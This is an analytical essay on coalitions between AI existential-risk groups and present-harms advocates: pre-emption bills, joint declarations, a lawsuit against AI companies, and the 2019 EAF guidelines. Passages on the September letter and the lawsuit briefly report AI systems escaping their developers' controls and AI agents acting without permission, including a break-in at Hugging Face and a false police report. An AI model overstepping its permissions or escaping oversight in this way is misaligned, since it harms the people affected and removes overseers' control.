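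The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode do not appear on the list. Their absence is weak evidence that they supported the bill, because Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the bill's most active opponents, is also missing. Its president, Brad Carson, called pre-emption a "generational mistake", and the group paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control, but said states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection than this proposal would.

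Civil-rights groups considered the omissions as serious as the pre-emption. "Leaving civil rights behind is unacceptable," said Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Center for Civil Rights and Technology in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). Over 200 state legislators from 42 states, led by a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican, also signed a letter against the draft, according to MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that some opposition came from industry, so advocates were not solely responsible for the draft's difficulties.

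In July Obernolte, Trahan and the same four co-sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026), one of them, Scott Peters, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving it. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. It would still override the California, New York and Illinois laws on advanced models, but it would explicitly spare child-safety laws and several others.

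Advocates of AI safety disagreed about this exchange. Nat Purser, who works on AI auditing at the non-profit AVERI, had been concerned about the June draft but praised the new bill's "narrower preemption" in a set of endorsements on Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the pre-emption in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

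Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against Trahan's draft in her own state, then acknowledged that the next version was better, which is how a threat to walk away is supposed to work. It is hard to tell how much its advertisements contributed to the change, because unions, state legislators and lawyers also opposed the same clause.

### The September letter

Action became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when AI systems escaped their developers' controls in several incidents and employees of AI companies issued public warnings. By mid-September, senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported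 that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

On 16 September twenty organisations sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The existential-risk signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute. Other signatories included Common Cause, Public Citizen, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Bores signed as an individual, as did Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about extinction for decades.

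The letter made three main demands:

- The government, and not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine the models, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Federal law should set a minimum that states remain free to exceed.

Each side gave the other something. Consumer and good-government groups endorsed the statement that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Existential-risk organisations publicly defended the states' powers, on which their partners' laws depend. They did so two days after a report that a Senate bill might include measures they wanted, a duty of care and a power to block models, without preserving the states' powers. Their position worked against their aims if it made a strong bill less likely to pass, but it also protected their own state laws.

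The partners' own concerns got less space. The letter mentions measures on whistleblowers and children's chatbots as also deserving attention, but doesn't make them conditions for supporting a bill. It doesn't mention biased hiring or wages. No union or civil-rights organisation signed it, and neither did the AI Now Institute, though unions, civil-rights organisations and AI Now had all signed the letter against the Great American AI Act. Eight of the twenty organisations signed both letters.

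The difference has several possible explanations. Unions may have disliked the reference to extinction or the focus on advanced models, or nobody may have asked them. The earlier letter also opposed a bill, which is an easier task, and it listed child safety, music, hiring and biological weapons among the subjects at stake.

The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the November election. Opponents of pre-emption could count the delay as a partial success, since a federal bill can't override state laws unless it passes, but advocates of binding standards could not.

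Other groups then put pressure on candidates. In October Guardrails Action, which had signed the letter against the Great American AI Act, warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Two weeks later a youth-led group published goals that combined preventing catastrophes, leaving states free to pass their own laws and protecting people from digital fakes (Gold, 2026, *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users*). By then catastrophic risk had become one item in a broader programme, and candidates could hear about it from groups not known mainly for warning about extinction.

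### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among legislators. Anthropic often supports regulation and says that AI could cause a catastrophe, so critics sometimes treat it as part of the existential-risk movement. But it also sells the products that such laws regulate. The response to its draft shows why it is useful to distinguish the company from the advocacy groups.

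The draft required outside evaluations for catastrophic risk but let evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department could block a dangerous model only by persuading a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement. The draft left child-safety laws in place but overrode state laws on advanced AI, including SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

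Some of the harshest criticism came from organisations concerned with that risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that courts would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, including harm to the developer, but not the harm of leaving it available. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Purser, who had welcomed the narrower pre-emption in the FRONTIER Act, objected that Anthropic's draft would override state safety laws without creating a federal system that could adapt.

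The draft has some merit. Hashim, who is highly critical of it, thinks its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research improved on the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also had reason to want judges involved. In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make the company withdraw its most advanced public model, and Bullock criticised the government for acting without due process, whether or not the decision was justified. A court hearing would restrain officials from acting arbitrarily, but it would also slow down conscientious officials in an emergency.

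Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the pre-emption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

Child-safety groups and unions can reasonably fear that a company will trade away state laws to get a federal system that suits it. They have less reason to fear this of Encode after this episode, because Encode attacked the company's draft. But many existential-risk organisations have personal or financial connections with people at AI companies, and a partner may want to know about these connections before trusting such an organisation in a negotiation.

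### The bills pending in December 2026

By early December, members of Congress had three substantial proposals for regulating advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

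Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and then released a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | Binding safety standards | Who examines the models | Stronger state laws on advanced AI |
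|---|---|---|---|
| September letter | Government sets them | Independent evaluators | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Government sets them | Government staff inside the companies | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | A model needs approval before release | Independent organisations | Remain |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | None | Independent organisations | Remain |
| Anthropic's October draft | None | Evaluators who certify themselves | Overridden |

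SAFE comes closest to the letter's first demand and in some respects goes beyond it. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company increased its models' capabilities, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also hold developers liable for unintended things their models do to other people, which could help victims of present harms as well as of a catastrophe. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

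The letter may have helped to make pre-emption unacceptable, but the bills would look much the same if other causes were mainly responsible. The summer's incidents had alarmed legislators, state officials had been defending their powers for over a year, and Democrats won control of Congress in November. Democratic sponsors therefore had less reason to offer Republicans pre-emption in return for votes, although a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

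Leaving out pre-emption may also reduce support. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, though the two are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three proposals. None is law, and legislators will have to reintroduce any that this Congress does not pass before it ends in January. Advocates have so far won better terms in draft bills but have not shown that such a bill can pass.

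### Whether existential-risk organisations betrayed their partners

Present-harms advocates might fear that an existential-risk organisation would betray them, either by accepting the loss of state laws on child safety or discrimination in return for federal rules on catastrophic risk, or by dropping their clause from a bill to save its own. None of the cases above is a clear example of either. This is only modestly reassuring, because legislators and lobbyists make most such bargains in private, and an organisation can abandon a clause by not defending it.

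In California and New York, the biggest losses in the compromises were rules about catastrophic harm, which mattered most to the existential-risk side. Their partners did not lose clauses of their own, but they had few in the bills to begin with.

The original FRONTIER Act comes closest to the bargain that partners fear. It would have set federal rules on advanced AI in return for overriding state laws, and at least one prominent safety advocate welcomed its narrower terms. However, the state laws it would have overridden were mainly ones that existential-risk organisations had themselves campaigned for. Economic Security California Action had also sponsored SB 53, so it could still have objected that its partners had no right to give up the law without its consent.

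Bullock calls replacing state laws on catastrophic risk with strong federal equivalents "a very reasonable compromise". He predicts that if the Great American AI Act had clearly done only that, most of the AI safety community and some child-safety advocates would have supported it or stayed neutral. Unions and civil-rights groups that oppose any federal limit on state power therefore can't count on existential-risk organisations to keep opposing such limits with them indefinitely.

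He rejected the actual draft largely because it would also have blocked later, stronger state laws on advanced AI, which his own cause needed. He also thought it politically senseless to attack child-safety laws, which have powerful supporters, in a bill that offered those supporters nothing. These reasons are self-interested, and they would no longer apply if a federal bill gave existential-risk organisations everything they wanted and child-safety groups became weaker. Leicht urges safety advocates to make such a deal with the tech right, combining pre-emption with rules on advanced AI.

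The Alliance for Secure AI has argued for separating oversight of advanced AI from the question of federal and state authority. A staff member wrote in Fortune (2026) that Congress should judge a federal framework by whether it improves that oversight, and need not settle every question of federal and state authority in the same bill. That would let each partner keep its own laws, but it would give up the main thing Republicans such as Obernolte wanted in exchange for their votes.

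The signatories of the September letter committed to more than this by asking Congress to preserve the states' right to go beyond federal rules. But the letter also says that Congress should not remove strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards", which leaves some room to argue about exchanging them for stronger ones. The letter against the Great American AI Act left a similar ambiguity. A child-safety group could remove it by asking its partners to name the state laws they would defend even if a federal bill met all their demands on advanced AI. An existential-risk organisation could fairly ask for the same promise, because the exemptions offered in 2025 would have protected children's laws but not SB 53.

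## Joint declarations, the autonomous-weapons campaign and a lawsuit

Several alliances between existential-risk organisations and other advocates have produced statements, diplomatic talks and a court filing, but not yet a bill, so it is harder to tell whether they have changed anything. The oldest opposes weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

### Autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch and other human-rights and disarmament groups formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, before the Future of Life Institute existed. Governments held their first talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, under a convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers.

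The Future of Life Institute took up the cause in July 2015 with an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". More than 1,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed it before its release. They warned that the weapons, which would require no rare materials, would be cheap to mass-produce and would soon reach terrorists and dictators. Human-rights groups relied more on the laws of war, arguing that a machine cannot judge whether an attack would kill too many civilians and that there might be nobody to hold responsible for an unlawful killing. The researchers and the human-rights groups argued for the same ban without mentioning extinction.

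In November 2017 the institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short drama in which palm-sized drones use face recognition to hunt down politicians and student activists. The campaign showed it to diplomats in Geneva, and millions of people watched it online. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, objected in *IEEE Spectrum* that armies could build defences against such drones and that governments were not mass-producing them to kill civilians. Russell and several colleagues defended the film in the same magazine. In 2018 more than 160 companies and organisations signed the institute's pledge not to help make or use lethal autonomous weapons.

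The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on these weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. A second, a year later, passed by 166 to 3 and set up consultations in New York. Russia voted against both. In the resolutions, the Assembly asked for reports and meetings but did not prohibit anything. The UN secretary-general had called for a treaty by 2026, but ten years after the open letter, governments had not opened formal negotiations on one. Their expert group in Geneva was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a decision to negotiate. The General Assembly could start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But the major military powers could refuse to join, as the nuclear powers did then.

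Governments were already discussing the subject, so the institute cannot take credit for starting those discussions. It contributed scientists' names and a vivid film. Showing that these mattered would require evidence such as a government that changed its position after hearing from the scientists, or diplomats' records that cite them. The history is better evidence about the fear of absorption, in which a richer partner takes over the agenda. Human-rights groups had already set the campaign's goal when the institute arrived, and they did not have to give it up.

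Armed forces can change suppliers. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the use of Anthropic's AI in lethal weapons without human oversight. OpenAI obtained its own Pentagon contract within days. One company's refusal may therefore achieve little without a rule that also binds its competitors.

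### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the 2023 pause letter, which called for a six-month pause and a list of other measures, the statement set no time limit and made no other demands.

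The signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

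Such a short text could attract people who wanted different things. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. Other supporters clearly wanted a ban. A legislator drafting a bill would have to choose between these aims and decide who measures scientific consensus.

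The statement quoted several powerful people who had not signed it. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* lists Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. The range of signatories shows that unease about superintelligence crosses party lines, but the people best placed to act on it, including the four executives who could have slowed the work at their own companies, did not sign.

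### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The institute's next project had a much longer list of demands. In late January 2026 about 90 people met at a Marriott in New Orleans at the invitation of the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark. Nguyen reports that church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and allies of Donald Trump did not know who else was coming until they walked in. The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, told Nguyen that companies' size and money tend to make their view dominant at such events.

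The result, published on 4 March, was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). News reports at the time mentioned 34 principles, but the published text has 33, under five headings:

| Heading | Examples |
|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | An off-switch for powerful systems; no superintelligence until the conditions of the October statement are met |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No AI monopolies; no bailouts for AI companies |
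| Protecting the human experience | No exploiting children's emotional attachment; tests of chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts |
| Human agency and liberty | No legal personhood for AI; control over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability | Liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives |

According to Nguyen, 94% of those present approved even the least popular principle. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, since the institute had chosen the guests and the signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. But signatories also contributed to the text. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, missed the meeting but helped with the drafting, and said that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

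*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders all endorsed the declaration. More than 40 organisations backed it at its launch, and its website now claims 313. The larger number is weak evidence of political strength, because the published list includes a travel website and several small businesses, and repeats some names.

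Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, is a more surprising signatory. In 2023 she was chief adviser to the AI Now Institute and mocked the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to the institute's *AI Risks Leading Humanity to Extinction, Experts Warn*. She may have changed her mind about the risk, but even a critic who thinks extinction warnings are advertising could accept nearly all of the declaration. It never mentions extinction. It blames companies for concentrating power and requires them to describe their systems' abilities honestly, which she had accused them of failing to do.

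The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labour organisation, signed with a written reservation. In a supplementary statement, it said that work must be "central to any policy debate around AI", demanded collective bargaining, copyright protection and workers' civil rights, and warned against treating the adoption of AI as inevitable. Such a reservation lets a group sign without implying that the common text covers what its members most need. The AFL-CIO itself, the main American union federation, did not sign. Nguyen's article carries a correction because the Future of Life Institute had wrongly listed the federation as a signatory.

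The text has no principle on discrimination, though the labour institute's statement mentions the subject, and nothing specific about policing or immigration. The search for near-unanimity may explain these gaps. Bannon and a civil-rights group can agree that a chatbot should not manipulate a child, but they would probably disagree about racial bias in police software. A text that needs support from almost everyone in such a politically mixed group will tend to leave out issues that divide left from right, including several of the present-harms advocates' main concerns.

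The AI Now Institute, DAIR and the Center for Civil Rights and Technology do not appear on the published list of organisations, and neither does the Center for AI Safety. They may have refused, not been asked or had other priorities. The guest list is private, so outsiders cannot tell who declined an invitation to New Orleans or why.

### The poll

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a survey of 1,004 likely voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. According to its *New Poll* (2026), 80% preferred a description of AI that serves people under strong rules, while 10% preferred one of fast progress with few rules. Among Trump voters, the split was 73% to 14%.

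Each description bundled several ideas. The first included privacy, protection for children and accountable companies, so the result doesn't show which of these people wanted or what they would give up for them. The questions on single principles are more useful. Support for banning superintelligence until the two conditions are met was 69%, the lowest published result for a single principle. Only 9% opposed the ban, so most of those who didn't support it were undecided. Two other principles each had 77% support: that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment, and that AI-generated content should be labelled if people could mistake it for human work.

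This fits the view that existential-risk organisations need popular issues such as child safety more than child-safety groups need the issue of superintelligence. But agreeing with a statement takes no effort, and the survey had no question about whether any of these principles would change a person's vote.

### Secrecy and Steve Bannon

The meeting's secrecy made it easier for opponents to talk. Under the Chatham House Rule, which applied in New Orleans, participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it or who attended. A union official could speak frankly to a Trump ally without having to explain it to members the next day. But the members cannot find out what their representative conceded, or whether anyone proposed a principle on discrimination that was rejected. Publishing the final text only partly answers this objection, because what was left out also matters.

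Alan Minsky of the Progressive Democrats of America, who attended, told Nguyen that he could not foresee opposition to the declaration from the left or the right, but opposition came from the right. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* described the meetings as "carefully engineered" and the movement as a fake built by effective altruists to infiltrate conservative politics. It pointed to Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show *War Room*, who attended the New Orleans meeting and works for the group Humans First. Allen had already said that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement and a declaration could only inspire one. Both could be partly right. Organisers planned and paid for the meetings, as they do in most campaigns, but that doesn't make the public's worries about AI fake.

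Bannon's involvement is a problem for the left-wing partners because he campaigns for mass deportation and many union members are immigrants. *War Room* also promoted a series of Humans First town halls, according to Spitfire News. Guests at an event in Tallahassee included Amy Kremer, whose organisation had held the permit for the rally that preceded the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A teachers' union that signed the declaration did not endorse those events, but it now shares a movement's name with their organisers.

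Weingarten's defence was that legislators would worry more if several unions, religious organisations and some allies from the other party made the same demand. Allen argued from principle, telling NBC News that even one's ideological opponents should have some say over the technology (*Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*).

Weingarten's argument is persuasive, and it matches the finding that committees prefer bills with varied support. But it supports only joint acts that legislators will notice. A union and Bannon could each tell Republican senators that they want AI companies held liable, without appearing together. That would keep most of the political benefit and lend Bannon less respectability.

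Javorsky also said she kept hearing in New Orleans that there would be no "luxury of debating all of those other issues" unless people got AI right. Critics objected in 2023 when Tegmark said much the same about extinction. The remark may show real agreement, since it came from the participants. A group that works on housing or police violence still has reason to be wary, because a partner could use the same reasoning to postpone that group's issues indefinitely.

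### The coalition that followed

Some of the participants have since set up a permanent organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 members. It plans to coordinate work on state, federal and international policy, test campaign messages and help countries other than the United States and China develop a common strategy. Its founders include Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, and the businessman Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty had endorsed the declaration with a reservation about its provisions on liability and competition.

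The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, the consultancy Ergo Impact and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. It includes no union, church or child-safety group. The unions gave the declaration much of its political weight, but unless the coalition gives them a vote, they will have less say over what it does next and could be absorbed without anyone acting in bad faith.

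### One demand or many

Advocates who agree on an alliance still disagree about how much it should ask for. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want an alliance that asks only for a ban on superintelligence. They believe that any company or country that builds it with present methods will cause human extinction. If they are right, a law that protects children and workers but lets the research continue would be almost worthless. A single demand also allows people who disagree on other issues to join. A conservative who opposes antitrust law could sign the October statement but might object to the declaration's principle against monopolies. Since a ban would have to be international, it would also need the support of governments that have no interest in an American programme on jobs or liability.

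The declaration's organisers chose a shared programme. Ekō, a campaign group collecting signatures for the declaration, tells supporters about surveillance, addicted children and higher energy bills as well as runaway AI. A shared programme gives groups that doubt superintelligence is near a reason to join, and each partner can ask the others for help with its own principle. But politicians can pick the easiest item. A governor could sign a law on labelling AI-generated videos, claim to have responded to the movement and do nothing about superintelligence or layoffs.

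The dispute depends on whether a broad alliance makes a ban on superintelligence more or less likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a narrow alliance has a 5% chance of winning a ban. A broad alliance has a 60% chance of winning rules on children's chatbots, and its extra members raise the chance of a ban to 8%. Yudkowsky and Soares should then prefer the broad alliance, even if they give the chatbot rules no weight. But if legislators lose interest in AI after passing the chatbot rules, the chance of a ban might fall to 3%, and they should prefer the narrow one. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

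Advocates can also join both kinds of alliance. Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, endorsed the declaration as an individual, and the declaration repeats the October demand almost word for word. A present-harms group should join the narrow alliance only if it wants the ban for its own sake, since the alliance offers nothing else. The broad alliance is worth more if the group can get its partners to lobby for its principle rather than just list it.

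Signing a declaration commits people to little. Suleyman, who did not sign the October statement, now appears near the top of the declaration's list of supporters. In November 2025, he had announced a team at Microsoft to build superintelligence. He calls its approach "humanist" and may see no conflict with the declaration, but his signature doesn't oblige Microsoft to stop.

An unusual clause in a bill would be better evidence that the declaration had influenced policy than a general similarity, because many of the declaration's demands, such as outside oversight and developer liability, are older than the declaration. If a legislator who had met the signatories added criminal penalties for executives, or a duty for AI advisers to put their clients' interests first, the declaration would be a plausible cause. It would also be a plausible cause if Republicans close to Bannon voted for a bill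 that they had earlier opposed. The institute is also spending up to $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Unlike a national poll, surveys taken before and after the advertisements, both in those states and in similar states without them, would show whether they changed opinion.

### The lawsuit against AI companies

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to halt the development of more powerful AI, in a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). All but the fund also endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, as did a legal non-profit that is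 helping to represent the plaintiffs. The declaration may have helped them find each other, although Public Citizen and the Alliance also had contact through the fight over state AI laws.

The Irreplaceable Education Fund shares its name with Irreplaceable, a new advocacy group that promises its supporters "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown". The group's programme covers jobs, children's safety, electricity bills and existential risk. The complaint begins more narrowly, with incidents in which AI systems acted without permission. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, and later ones involved an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs present these incidents as harm already happening and as a warning of worse, up to the death of every human being.

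The plaintiffs also use the companies' own warnings against them. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". It cites a securities filing in which Anthropic said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Such statements, which critics have long called free advertising, could become admissions in court that the companies knew of the danger.

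The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five such practices, including developing superintelligence, using AI to improve itself without human direction, and releasing systems that can escape control. No statute clearly forbids building superintelligence, so the case may depend heavily on the plaintiffs' further claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

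The plaintiffs must also show that they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible. The order they want would stop companies from developing or releasing more capable systems, and stop AI systems from directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Persuading a judge to impose this on an industry that Congress has left alone will probably be harder than showing a loss.

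The request puts the existential-risk side's main demand first. A freeze would do little about the chatbots children already use or the software employers already have, unless the companies agreed to change those products as part of a settlement. The Heat Initiative may have joined because it thinks more capable systems would be worse for children, or because it expects the publicity to help its own campaigns.

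By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. An order to stop training a model would be the clearest evidence that the alliance had changed what companies do. The plaintiffs could also have an effect without winning if the case forced companies to release internal documents and legislators then used them to write a law.

Other lawsuits will make it hard to tell how much credit the non-profits' case deserves. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026 and asked a judge in September to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI said that it paused training of its most capable models after that request and would not resume until it had further safeguards, Bot Mutiny reports, citing Reuters. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. A separate lawsuit accuses several companies of illegally agreeing to slow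 AI down, so a company that stops work to satisfy other plaintiffs may give the plaintiffs in that case more evidence. If OpenAI extends its pause, the non-profits will need to show that their case was the reason, rather than Florida's.

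## Funding, conditions and the testimony of people involved

Grant records, internal documents and first-hand accounts sometimes show what partners promised each other before they made public requests, or what one of them stopped saying to keep a funder's support. Bills and court filings show the public requests but rarely these private arrangements. The best-documented private bargain, from 2019, concerned how people wrote about the far future.

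### The 2019 communication guidelines

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a suffering-focused organisation that later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, worked on "s-risks", meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. EAF said that people working on s-risks had hardly collaborated with people working on extinction risks before 2018, although both groups worried about AI, and that its research had received less attention as a result. An obvious obstacle was that some suffering-focused writers were so pessimistic about the future that they could make extinction look like an improvement.

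In 2019 EAF and Nick Beckstead, who managed grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), produced a pair of guidelines. *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* (Vollmer, Torges and colleagues, 2019) was written for people who shared EAF's priorities, and *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (Beckstead, 2019) for people who wrote about existential risk. Endorsers of Beckstead's document included Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

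| Subject | Requests to suffering-focused writers | Requests to existential-risk writers |
|---|---|---|
| The future | Discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without saying that the future could be bad overall | Acknowledge that the future could contain great suffering even if humanity survives |
| Disagreements about values | Include the best arguments against your own position, and mention that many effective altruists accept them | Point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average |
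| The other side's work | Consider acknowledging that preventing extinction also improves the long-term future | Mention ways to prevent extreme suffering, if you are comfortable doing so and the audience is receptive |
| Comments on drafts | Consider asking people with different views | For major works, consider asking somebody who knows the s-risk perspective |
| Conflicts with honesty | Choose honesty | Choose the truth |

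Vollmer and colleagues were worried about people who combined three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that they should maximise expected value as they judge it, whatever others think, and that they should act on their ideas even when this leads to unconventional actions. Such a person might try to cause extinction or sabotage efforts to prevent it. EAF already argued against the second belief and considered the third a core part of effective altruism, so it asked writers to promote the first less. The request covered blogs, social media, talks and scholarly publications, but writers could still circulate riskier texts privately among researchers.

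EAF listed what it hoped to gain in return, including regular retreats with leading alignment researchers, advice from senior people and "increased access to large donors". It soon got some of these. In May 2019, 21 researchers from organisations including DeepMind and OpenAI attended its workshop near San Francisco, and EAF staff commented on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk.

In July, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to EAF of $1 million over two years. Half of that would cover about half of EAF's planned 2020 spending. Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Effective Altruism Foundation*, lists Beckstead as one of two investigators. The funder wrote that it had "felt ambivalent" about EAF's work, and that a major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to focus more on objectives that people with different values share.

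When EAF described the arrangement publicly that December, a reader objected that it was lopsided. The reader argued that people who think happiness can outweigh suffering already have reason to worry about a future full of misery, so they gave up little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused writers had to give space to arguments against their own values. EAF replied that the requests in the two documents were fairly similar, and that balanced writing would persuade more effective altruists anyway.

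The reader was right about the philosophy, but EAF cared more about getting people to work on preventing s-risks than about winning the argument. It gave up what it valued less for what it valued more, in line with the theory of moral trade. The trade hurt those who most wanted to spread the pessimistic view. EAF acknowledged that it did not speak for all suffering-focused people, yet it asked all of them to keep to the terms it had accepted.

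### Knutsson's criticism

One of those people was Simon Knutsson, a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm who had worked for EAF's research arm. Stefan Torges, one of EAF's directors, sent him both documents on 18 July 2019, and Knutsson asked EAF to remove him from its website eleven days later. In October, Knutsson (2019) published an essay accusing people in effective altruism of using money and connections to suppress competing ethical views.

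Knutsson quotes Torges's message, which called the guidelines a "coordinated effort" and said that EAF would now promote pessimism about the future "to a lesser extent". Torges also asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which a journal had already accepted. The paper challenged the kind of moral views that Beckstead and Ord seemed to hold. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press him. Knutsson also writes that somebody told him, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed the guidelines.

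Knutsson's most serious suspicion is that Open Philanthropy used the grant partly to buy silence. He says he "gathers" from a conversation with an EAF manager that the funder might not have made the grant without the guidelines. On 31 October he asked Open Philanthropy whether it had attached any such condition, openly or implicitly. Its communications officer answered twice that the funder had nothing to add to the grant page. Knutsson put similar questions to Torges, who said first that he could share nothing further and then that EAF was not interested in discussing the matter. Both sets of replies are available only in Knutsson's paraphrase, because neither man told him whether he could publish them.

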